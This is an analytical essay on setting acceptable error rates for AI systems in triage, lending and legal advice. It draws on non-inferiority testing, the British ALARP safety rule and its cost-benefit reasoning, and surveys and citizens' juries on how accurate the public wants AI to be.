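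Random assignment rules out easier applicants as the explanation for the machine's results. But the experiment gives a baseline only for defaults, since the lender could not count how many applicants it wrongly refused. Jansen and colleagues reported in an earlier presentation that the machine also charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher. A lender could reasonably say that the machine beat its staff, but borrowers who paid more for the same car might disagree.

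### Setting the margin

Any test uses a sample, so an AI may look better or worse than the humans by chance. An AI is non-inferior if the test rules out a shortfall against the humans as large as a set margin, and superior if it rules out any shortfall. Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data, according to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026).

Suppose nurses catch 66% of emergencies and an AI catches 70%, with 300 emergencies in each of two independent samples. The AI leads by 4 points. The standard error, which measures how much that lead would vary from one sample to another, is:

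√(0.66 × 0.34 / 300 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 300) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −3.5 to +11.5 points. The whole interval lies above −5, so the AI passes a test with a 5-point margin, but it would fail with a 3-point margin. Because the interval includes zero, we can't conclude from this test that the AI is better than the nurses.

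A small test that found "no significant difference" would also not show that the two were equal, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against this mistake. With 30 emergencies in each sample, the same percentages would give an interval from about −20 to +28 points, so the difference would not be significant even though the AI could be far worse.

Larger samples narrow the interval. To show that a 4-point lead was more than chance, the health line would need about 1,040 emergencies in each sample, or about 52,000 callers at a base rate of 2%. Giving nurses and AI the same cases usually requires fewer cases. If both assessed the same 300 emergencies, and the AI caught 30 that the nurses missed but missed 18 that the nurses caught, the lead would still be 4 points but the interval would shrink to between −0.5 and +8.5. For data like this, *Confidence Is Not a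 Promise* uses McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two disagree.

Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. If nurses catch 132 of every 200 emergencies, an AI that catches 122 would pass with a 5-point margin, which means ten more missed emergencies per 10,000 callers. Medical trials offer some precedents. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a margin of 3.5 points in a trial of a blood-clot drug, where the outcome was another clot or death, and 8 points in a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. A margin for missed heart attacks should probably be closer to 3.5 points.

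*Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), on software that detects seizures in newborns, instead bases the margin on how much human experts disagree. This makes the margin less arbitrary. But the margin can widen as experts disagree more, so an AI may face its easiest test in the tasks that people do least consistently. The paper limits this problem by using the smallest of the bounds it calculates.

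The health line also needs a margin for false alarms, and it should keep comparing new systems with the original nurses. If it compared each system only with the last one, three replacements, each 5 points worse, would lower sensitivity from 66% to 51%.

### Whether an AI should have to beat the human

Philosophers call this the double-standard debate. It began with the question of whether an AI should have to explain its decisions better than people explain theirs. Mainz and colleagues extended it from transparency to accuracy.

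One argument for a stricter standard is that an AI repeats its mistakes. If nurses each miss 34% of emergencies and their errors are independent, two nurses in a row will both miss only about 12% (0.34 × 0.34). But a patient who describes the same symptoms twice to the same AI may get the same wrong answer twice. Most of ChatGPT Health's misses, for example, came from a single asthma scenario.

There is evidence of the same problem on a larger scale in lending. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared car loans just above and just below the credit scores at which two lenders automated more of their decisions. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated and human decisions performed about equally well. For loans made after it began, automated approval raised the chance of default within 12 months by 3.6 percentage points, and within 36 months by 14.3 points, compared with human approval.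 Human underwriters had cut loan sizes and shortened repayment periods, while the models still used pre-pandemic patterns.

The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The 14.3 points are hard to take at face value because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months. The estimate also covers only borrowers near the cut-offs whose applications would otherwise have gone to a person. Khoei found a change in the same direction when comparing fully automated lenders with lenders that also used people, and it was concentrated among borrowers with lower incomes and credit scores.

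Human errors are not independent either, since nurses at one hospital share training and habits. An organisation can also correct a shared software fault everywhere at once. More importantly, a stricter overall limit would not prevent shared faults. An AI could beat the nurses by ten points overall and still miss every case of one illness. Shared faults are a better reason to set separate limits for the most dangerous kinds of case and to have people ready to take over when conditions change.

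A second argument for strictness is that people have more trouble contesting an AI's decision. A patient can tell a nurse that the pain is getting worse. A credit analyst can ring the car dealer about a confusing application, as Khoei describes, whereas an automated system may reject it outright. The strength of this argument depends on how many errors people get corrected. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and reverse three in ten of those refusals on appeal. That leaves 7% wrongly refused, so an AI with no appeal process could wrongly refuse at most 7% without leaving applicants worse off. An AI whose refusals went through the same appeal process, with the same success rate, could wrongly refuse 10% before appeals. This is a good reason to measure the human baseline after corrections, but it doesn't justify a stricter limit for an AI that people can challenge just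 as easily.

Mainz and colleagues give two reasons for a laxer standard. The first is cost. A cheaper AI frees money for other patients, so it could improve health overall even if it is slightly less accurate. They add that the savings must bring a net medical gain, and that many ethicists would object to missing a few stomach cancers to treat many broken ankles slightly better. In their example, AI screening for diabetic eye disease in Singapore could save about $15 million a year by 2050, but it involves no loss of accuracy and so doesn't test the trade-off. The argument is reasonable for a health service that can show where the money will go, but weaker for a private lender, whose savings may never reach the people it wrongly refuses.

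Their second reason is speed, which they illustrate with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians assess 100 patients and miss five cases, while an AI misses ten and raises more false alarms. But the clinicians take longer, and ten of the patients they correctly diagnose die because treatment came too late. If every missed patient also dies, the clinicians lose 15 patients and the AI loses ten. Fewer patients die with the AI as long as more than five of those the clinicians diagnose die from the delay.

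This is a good argument against judging an AI by accuracy alone, but it does little to support a laxer standard. If the hospital counts deaths, the AI does better than the clinicians by the same standard that applies to them. The benefit also depends on the task. Mainz and colleagues cite a system that predicts sepsis a median of five hours before clinical signs appear. Triage at the hospital door may offer much less time to save. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 Kaiser patients with one of three dangerous conditions, of whom nurses had undertriaged 36.7%. Doctors ordered a brain scan 2.4 minutes later for undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain, and a chest scan 8.9 minutes later for those with a torn aorta. Some later delays were longer, including 64 minutes before patients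 with a torn aorta left for further care. For major heart attacks, undertriage barely changed the time to a heart tracing, because the hospitals had a rapid procedure for these patients at every triage level.

The remaining argument for leniency is that even a mediocre AI might be better than nothing for people who would otherwise get no help, such as the night callers or a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer. But people without professional advice still make decisions, and the AI could do worse. Suppose 200 night callers have an emergency and all follow an AI that catches 60% of emergencies, so 120 go to hospital. If only 60 would have gone without advice, the AI gets 60 more people to hospital. If 140 would have gone anyway, 20 fewer go. A health line that wants to relax the limit for these callers should first find out what they do now. It should also restore the usual limit once a nurse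 becomes available, or the people with the fewest alternatives will be left with the weaker service.

Matching human performance is a poor goal if humans do the task badly. An AI that only matched Kaiser's nurses would leave a third of critically ill patients outside the two most urgent levels. Sax and colleagues found that patients taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk of undertriage, and suggested flagging them to the triage nurse. If a hospital can add that flag cheaply, it shouldn't leave it out just because its AI already does as well as the nurses.

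## Reducing errors as far as is reasonably practicable

Under ALARP, a hospital lists the safeguards that would reduce errors, adopts each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it averts, and accepts the error rate that is left. It would therefore have to add a cheap safeguard like the insulin flag.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule comes from British workplace law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" precautions meant less than everything physically possible. A mine owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and can leave out a precaution only by showing that this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE),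 publishes guidance for its inspectors called *ALARP "at a glance"*, which takes its definition from this judgment.

ALARP can require a safeguard that costs more than the harm it averts, even though the safeguard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This is because HSE presumes that the organisation will adopt the safeguard unless the organisation proves that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

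Most employers never need to weigh risk against cost directly, because HSE normally compares their precautions with recognised good practice, which it settles in discussion with employers, unions and others. It expects a direct comparison mainly where good practice is missing or doesn't fit, and gives new technology as an example. Hospitals that use AI for triage will often be in that position.

### HSE's three bands

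HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands and suggests boundaries for risks of death.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
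| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind these bands.

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 a construction worker's yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. In practice, the duty to keep reducing risks within the tolerable band therefore matters much more than the upper limit.

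The bands are harder to apply to triage. Suppose that one in 40 missed emergencies ends in a death that prompt care would have prevented, and that each person rings the health line once a year. System A's 20 misses per 10,000 callers would then cause half a death on average, an annual risk of 1 in 20,000, which is tolerable. System B's 80 misses would cause two deaths, or 1 in 5,000, which is unacceptable. To reach the broadly acceptable band, the health line could miss only one emergency per 25,000 callers, which would require a sensitivity of 99.8%.

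But HSE intended the public limit for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. Callers to the health line are already ill. If the line sent nobody to hospital, five callers in 10,000 would die, so even System B prevents three of those deaths. Closing the line because B exceeds the limit could leave callers worse off, depending on what they would do without it. The ALARP duty suits triage better than the limit does, because it depends only on what each extra safeguard would achieve.

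HSE is also concerned about many deaths from one cause. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE did not design this figure for software, but the concern is relevant to an AI that many hospitals share, because one fault could harm patients in all of them.

### Two safeguards for the health line

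In health and safety, an organisation can judge whether a safeguard is reasonably practicable by dividing its cost by the value of the harm it would avert. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' copy of HSE's draft advice, allows the organisation to reject the safeguard if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor".

HSE has no formula for this factor. Its rules of thumb, which come from the nuclear industry, are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. HSE didn't calculate the figure for patients, but it is a reasonable starting point.

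Suppose the health line uses System A and considers two safeguards. In the first, a nurse rings back the 500 callers who scored just below the threshold. The nurse catches six of the 20 missed emergencies but also sends 50 people to hospital unnecessarily. The calls cost £12 each and the unnecessary trips £300 each, for a total of £21,000.

In the other, doctors hold a video consultation with each of the 7,804 callers who would still be told to stay at home after the call-backs. They catch seven of the 14 remaining emergencies, at a cost of £600 per caller.

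| | Nurse call-back | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 6 | 7 |
| Deaths averted | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Value of deaths averted | £339,600 | £396,200 |
| Cost | £21,000 | £4,682,400 |
| Cost divided by value | 0.06 | 11.8 |

The line has to adopt the call-back, which would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test. It can reject the doctors' review, because 11.8 is above the highest of HSE's rules of thumb. With the call-back in place, the line misses 14 in every 200 emergencies, and this 7% miss rate becomes its limit until a safeguard becomes cheaper or there is better evidence about the risk.

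The case against the doctors' review is not secure, though. HSE wants organisations to vary their assumptions, particularly when arguing against a safeguard. If one in 20 missed emergencies were fatal instead of one in 40, the ratio would fall to 5.9. If each consultation cost £150, it would fall to 3.0. At either ratio, rejecting the review would be justified with a factor of 2 but not 10. The callers' risk is still in the upper part of the tolerable band, which favours a high factor.

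The table also leaves out patients who survive a missed emergency with lasting damage. If the doctors also prevented about £10,300 of such harm in each of the seven emergencies they caught, the ratio would drop to 10. HSE values a non-fatal workplace injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more at £45,600, so £10,300 is a modest assumption. HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument in an ALARP decision, and this example shows why, since the ratio depends on which harms are counted.

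### Whether the test demands too much

A factor of 10 means spending up to £22.6 million to prevent one death. That may be fair for a chemical company that profits from a risk to its neighbours. But a public hospital has to take the money from other patients. If it could prevent a death elsewhere for £1 million, spending the doctors' review's £4.7 million there would prevent nearly five deaths instead of 0.175.

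HSE says that when it considers safety spending by a railway operator, it cannot ask whether the National Health Service (NHS) would make better use of the money, because that is a question for the government. A health service does have to ask whether its money would be better used elsewhere, so it has a good reason to use a factor close to 1, provided it can show that the money saved would go to patients. A private provider has no such reason if the saving would go to its shareholders.

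British lawyers also disagree about whether the test should require *gross* disproportion. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that in *Baker v Quantum* (2011) a judge in the UK's highest court called this requirement an "unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Nail's law firm had proposed essentially the same change to the taskforce, so it is not a neutral source.

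The UK government partly agreed. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) notes that no statute defines "grossly disproportionate" and promises a definition for nuclear employers, which the government intended to finalise before the end of 2026. The timetable may have slipped. Wangmo (2026) reported at the end of September, in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, that the Centre for British Progress had assessed some clarifications of risk definitions as over 90 days late.

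The nuclear industry is also the UK government's main example of ALARP going wrong. Regulators' guidance sets a target for public exposure from nuclear sites of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources. The government says this target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. The government has a motive to think so, because it wants to build reactors faster, but a target below 1% of ordinary exposure is some evidence that a rule with no fixed stopping point can gradually become too cautious.

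The value of a prevented death is also in dispute. Thomas (2019) argues that the UK figure has lost credibility and recommends another measure, the J-value, which divides a safeguard's cost by the maximum reasonable spending, as calculated from actuarial and economic data. Thomas goes too far in calling this fully objective, since somebody still has to decide what makes spending reasonable. The dispute hardly affects the health line's call-back, which would pass even if a prevented death were worth only £140,000, but it could easily change the answer for the doctors' review.

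### Health software and the European wording

England has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other care organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, each side has to do its own risk assessment. This suits AI triage, because the manufacturer knows how the model behaves and the hospital knows whether a nurse is free to ring patients back.

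The standards' guidance includes an example risk matrix that scores hazards from 1 to 5. A level 2 risk is acceptable if the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit. This test weighs cost and benefit equally, whereas HSE gives extra weight to safety. Under the guidance's test, the health line could reject the doctors' review even at £150 per caller.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that care bodies need only "have regard to" them. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both care bodies and IT providers. In 11 focus groups run by NHS England in 2025, manufacturers, care organisations and safety specialists supported keeping the requirements mandatory. All the groups said the standards lacked rules on governing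 AI, and participants consistently found the checks on compliance insufficient. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page invited views until 11 September 2026 on revising the standards.

Triage software may also count as a medical device, in which case its manufacturer will usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of such devices. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) presents ISO 14971 and the DCB standards as the most important for health IT in England. ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, evaluate those that remain, and monitor the product in use. The manufacturer must also set criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify them, so a manufacturer can choose a lenient limit and still comply.

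As written, European device law is stricter than ALARP. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines to mean as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. That definition lets a manufacturer stop when going further would harm patients, but it doesn't mention expense. If a manufacturer could build something like the doctors' review into its product, ALARP would let it leave the feature out because of the cost. Under the European wording, it would need a reason that concerned patients, such as the review delaying needed treatment.

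The same disagreement arose over the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable, especially if read narrowly, because a provider can nearly always do something more. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which added a reasonableness standard and let providers weigh costs against benefits. To keep providers from defining "reasonable" to suit themselves, they also wanted regulators to guide these judgements and affected people to contribute to them.

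The final Act supports either side, since it requires risks to be reduced as far as is "technically feasible" but covers only those that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate. The word "reasonably" supports reading ALARP into the Act, but "technically feasible" makes that reading harder to defend, because a safeguard can be feasible and ruinously expensive. A provider that rejects a feasible safeguard because of its cost is therefore taking a legal risk and should at least record its reasons.

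### Whether rights can have a price

Many people object to this kind of calculation on principle. If patients have a right to emergency care, or borrowers a right to fair treatment, showing that the right is expensive to respect shouldn't excuse an organisation from respecting it.

HSE takes the objection seriously. It contrasts an "equity-based" approach, which gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, with a "utility-based" one, which compares costs and benefits. HSE faults the utility-based approach for neglecting ethical considerations and setting no upper limit on risk. It also says that limits based on rights alone can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend disproportionate sums. HSE's three bands combine the two approaches. It normally treats risks in the top band as unacceptable, whatever their benefits, and considers costs only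 for risks below that band.

The money figure is also less offensive than it sounds. HSE says that the value of preventing a fatality is a value for small reductions in risk across many people, not the value of a real person's life. The nurse call-back reduces each caller's risk of death by 15 in a million, which is worth about £34 in the calculation. A hospital that refused to name any figure would still have to accept or reject the doctors' review, and rejecting it would imply that averting 0.175 deaths was not worth £4.7 million.

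I think these replies succeed for accidental errors that could affect any caller, but are much weaker for discrimination. A lender whose model refuses applicants because of their race should not be able to defend itself by showing that a better model would be expensive. Regulators can treat such discrimination as HSE treats risks in its top band, by prohibiting it outright and applying ALARP only to the errors that remain.

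### Credit and legal advice

Lenders have no agreed monetary value for the harm caused by a wrongful refusal. HSE accepts qualitative estimates where nobody can put a monetary value on a harm, but a lender can often do better by working backwards from the cost of a safeguard.

Suppose a lender has staff review 1,000 applications that its model narrowly refused. The review reverses 100 wrongful refusals and costs $40,000 net of the profits and losses on the extra loans, or $400 per reversal. With a disproportion factor of 2, the lender must keep the review if a wrongful refusal does at least $200 of harm to the applicant. People who cannot agree on an exact figure might still agree that losing a loan for a car to get to work does more than $200 of harm, and that losing one for a new television may not.

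ALARP also partly avoids the selective-labels problem, because a lender can see how many applicants approved on review repay their loans. That is enough to judge the review, although the lender still can't tell how many of the applicants it rejects would have repaid. A lender can therefore show that it has adopted every reasonable safeguard without knowing its failure rate.

In legal advice, the method works best for cheap safeguards. A chatbot that asks when an event happened before it discusses a claim might prevent some missed deadlines at almost no cost, so its provider should add the question without first estimating what a lost claim is worth. Having a lawyer check every answer is much harder to assess. If each check costs $200 and one in 500 saves a valid claim, the provider pays $100,000 per claim saved. That is 20 times the value of a $5,000 claim, so the provider could reject the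 check for small debts. But there is no accepted monetary value for a deportation that a lawyer could have prevented. The provider could send only those cases to a lawyer, but that decision would rest almost entirely on a judgement about how serious they are.

### Who does the weighing

The organisation that creates a risk usually makes the ALARP judgement about it and pays for the safeguards. HSE holds that organisation legally responsible for managing the risk. This makes sense because the organisation knows its own operations best, but it also has a motive to overstate costs and understate harm.

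HSE's figures show how strong the motive can be. Of the £2,264,000 cost of a workplace death, employers bear only £111,200, or about 5%, while victims and their families bear most of the rest. If the health line counted only the employer's share, it would value the benefit of the nurse call-back at £16,680 and reject it because it costs £21,000, even though the full benefit is 16 times the cost.

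In workplace safety, HSE can challenge such a judgement as an outside regulator. It inspects workplaces, orders improvements, stops dangerous work and prosecutes. Its prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25, and courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison. Credit decisions and legal advice fall outside HSE's remit. A lender that adopted ALARP voluntarily would be checking its own work unless a financial regulator asked to see the reasoning.

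Organisations could make that checking easier by publishing the safeguards they rejected, with each one's estimated cost, the harm it would have averted and the disproportion factor. A nurse or a borrowers' group could then point out that a call takes five minutes, not 20, or that the list omits an obvious safeguard.

Outsiders may also object to something that estimates of deaths and costs leave out. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government's safety advisers consulted the public on licensing companies that run adventure activities. Licensing was normally for much more dangerous work, such as making explosives, and the consultation document noted that few people had died in adventure activities. The public supported licensing anyway, and it became law in 1996. HSE suggests that people expect a very high standard of care from anyone who takes charge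 of children.

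## Asking the people affected

The public supported licensing adventure companies for a reason that death counts did not reflect. A health line could likewise ask callers which errors they would accept, through a survey, a preference exercise or a citizens' jury. A survey collects quick answers from many people, who usually have no chance to learn more first. In a preference exercise, people choose between options that are each better in one respect and worse in another, and their choices show how much of one benefit they would give up for the other. A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence, questions experts and argues for days before making recommendations.

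A good survey can show how opinion varies across a country, but not what people would think if they knew more. A preference exercise can produce a ratio between two errors but reveals little about people's reasons. Jurors give reasons, but a jury is too small to measure public opinion. If 15 of 36 jurors prefer an option, the share of the public who would agree could be 16 percentage points higher or lower, even if the jurors were a random sample.

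### Whether to ask at all

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to infer the public's preferences, assuming that society had already found an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as flying and hunting. On this evidence, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. The risk they accept also rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable.

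In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants thought most existing risks were too high and saw little relation between existing risks and benefits, but the risks they called acceptable rose with the benefits. People may therefore be willing to accept more risk in return for more benefit, as Starr described, without believing that existing risks follow this pattern.

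Fischhoff and colleagues have the better argument for AI errors. Behaviour reveals a preference only if people know the risk and have an alternative. Patients kept coming to Kaiser's hospitals despite the nurses' triage errors, but few can have known how common those errors were, and someone having a heart attack can hardly compare hospitals. A borrower whom a lender wrongly refuses doesn't see that the refusal was a mistake. But asking people also has a weakness, because they can demand more safety without giving anything up.

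### What people say in surveys

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) responded. For each of three medical tasks, respondents saw the current human performance and stated how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or wrongly refer. These are the results for chest pain.

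| | Nurse | AI that physicians wanted | AI that the public wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught, of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Other patients wrongly referred, of 100 | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted AI to beat humans at assessing sore throats and at detecting heart attacks from heart tracings.

The health line can't decide from these answers what to do about System A, which catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly refers 20% of other callers. It catches too few emergencies for either group but raises far fewer false alarms than either would allow. Among 10,000 callers, an AI that exactly met the physicians' limits would miss 10 emergencies and raise 4,900 false alarms, while A would miss 20 and raise 1,960. A is worse only if one missed emergency is worse than 294 false alarms. The physicians may well believe it is, but their answers don't show whether they do, because they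 gave a separate limit for each error.

After software for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues asked radiology staff how often such mistakes were acceptable. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023) reports that the average answer from 44 people was 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for humans. The software had made errors in 13% of cases in an earlier test, and human readers make errors in 10% to 14%, so the software and many human readers would have exceeded their respective limits.

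The Danish averages are fragile. The team excluded one person who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI, and including that answer would raise the AI average to 8.4%. The poll also covered secretaries and administrators, and it used a single error rate for both missed arthritis and false diagnoses.

Acceptable accuracy also depends on how the AI is used. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees. For AI that supports a dermatologist's own diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, compared with 38% for AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma. The response rate was 16.2%, and 41% of respondents said they lacked the experience to judge how accurate current tools are. A regulator would also struggle to use the answers,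 because "the best dermatologist" has no agreed error rate.

Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, came closer to a trade-off by asking 313 Dutch GPs about both missed cases and unnecessary referrals. The questions concerned acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, in patients without typical symptoms. About 70% would accept a miss rate between 0.1% and 1.0%, although most estimated the real rate at between 0.5% and 5.0%. Three-quarters wanted at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each real case. Harskamp and colleagues concluded that GPs could not meet both targets by clinical judgement alone, since a miss rate below 1% would mean referring virtually everyone.

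Whether the two targets conflict depends on how common the syndrome is. If 5% of patients have it, referring everyone causes 19 unnecessary referrals per real case, well within the GPs' limit, but the figure rises to 66 if only 1.5% have it.

The GPs' miss rates may also be less strict than they look. Harskamp and colleagues compare them with a published range of 0.7% to 2%, which counts missed cases as a share of all patients with chest pain. If the GPs meant the same measure and 5% of these patients have acute coronary syndrome, a 1% miss rate means missing one case of the syndrome in five. By comparison, the Swedish physicians would allow an AI to miss only one emergency in 20.

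Three of these four surveys asked only people who work in health care. Harskamp and colleagues left patients out because they were studying GPs' attitudes, but they concluded that science could not determine the acceptable ratio and that people outside medicine should join the discussion. The Swedish results suggest including them could change the answer, since the public was less willing than physicians to accept any missed emergencies.

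### The price of missing nobody

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of earlier studies, found that everyone wanted high accuracy but disagreed about the minimum, and that some thought AI should work "flawlessly". Arvidsson, who is also a GP, points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI could catch every serious disease by calling everyone sick, which would make it useless.

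Suppose the health line could lower System A's threshold in steps, with these results for 10,000 callers, of whom 200 have an emergency.

| Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 1,960 | |
| 95% | 10 | 3,400 | 144 |
| 99% | 2 | 6,500 | 388 |
| 100% | 0 | 9,800 | 1,650 |

Catching the last two emergencies adds 3,300 false alarms, because the system scores those two callers so low that the health line must send every caller for emergency care. A person who asks for zero misses may think that one miss is worse than 1,650 needless trips, or may assume that a better system could catch everyone without extra false alarms. The health line can't tell which from the answer "zero", so it can't use that answer to set a limit.

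Taking that answer literally could also lead to deaths. If the health line rejected System A for missing 20 emergencies and went back to nurses who catch 84%, it would miss 32. No test could prove that a system had met the limit, either. A system that caught all 300 emergencies in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

A preference exercise avoids the problem by showing people the table and asking them to choose a row. Someone who chooses 95% implies that a miss is worse than 144 false alarms but not worse than 388. More choices with different numbers would narrow that range. Researchers can run the exercise with thousands of people, but participants can't ask anyone questions, such as what happens to patients in a crowded emergency department.

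### What citizens' juries have chosen

In early 2019, two British juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, considered a related trade-off, whether an AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), each jury had 18 members, broadly similar to the English population, who sat for five days and received £500 each.

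The Jefferson Center, which developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s, helped design and run the sessions. Jurors learned how AI works and what data-protection law requires, and two experts argued opposite sides of the question. For each of four uses of AI, the jurors then watched a video from someone in the field, questioned a computer scientist, discussed the options and voted for one of three systems.

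| | Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Charging an offender or offering rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the criminal case, the most popular system would make more mistakes than human experts. Jurors who preferred explanations wanted people to be able to spot bias, challenge a decision and learn from it. In the stroke case, jurors cared more about saving lives. People may therefore tolerate a higher failure rate if they can find out about errors and contest them. A jury on lending should know whether applicants will receive reasons for the decisions made about them.

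One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls were drawn. The comparison is less convincing for patients who are passed over. Another juror worried that the data would favour people who were already healthier.

The voting also had weaknesses. The organisers invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker, but in the recruitment and criminal justice cases they heard from people who would use the system, not from job applicants or offenders. Every option was automated, so jurors could not vote for people to keep making the decision. In a 2018 YouGov poll published by the RSA, a British charity, 60% of respondents opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice.

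The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, helped fund the juries and drew on their findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, though the juries' votes did not bind the regulator.

Juries have also made more general recommendations when asked broader questions. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, describe a national jury on when AI should be used to detect or diagnose disease. The organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen households and selected 30 people from 109 eligible volunteers. Over 18 days, mostly online, the jurors studied four expert presentations on how AI and medical testing work and on the benefits and risks of AI. The 28 who finished made 15 recommendations. One was that AI must perform at least as well as current practice and that regulators should recheck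 this regularly.

That human baseline is more lenient than the Swedish public's demand for no missed emergencies. The evidence may have made the jurors more realistic, but the comparison is weak because nobody asked them for a number. Only 1.8% of invited households produced an eligible volunteer, so the jurors were probably also more interested in public affairs than most Australians.

In Ireland, 24 jurors met between September and December 2024 to discuss AI in health care. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that a recommendation needed at least 80% of jurors to love it, like it or be able to live with it. The jury passed 25 recommendations, including calls for a statutory regulator and human oversight. In the United States, 40 randomly selected residents spent eight days considering high-risk AI, including systems that use health records and government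 data. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports that they agreed an AI that violates someone's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". An error rate that counts only wrong predictions would miss that harm.

No jury appears to have set a numerical error limit for AI in any field, or to have considered errors in AI lending. The closest study on credit is *Credit where credit is due*, in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether consumers could spot mistakes in a credit-scoring algorithm's data or logic. How researchers explained a decision significantly affected how well people judged it, so anyone running a jury on lending should test the explanations first.

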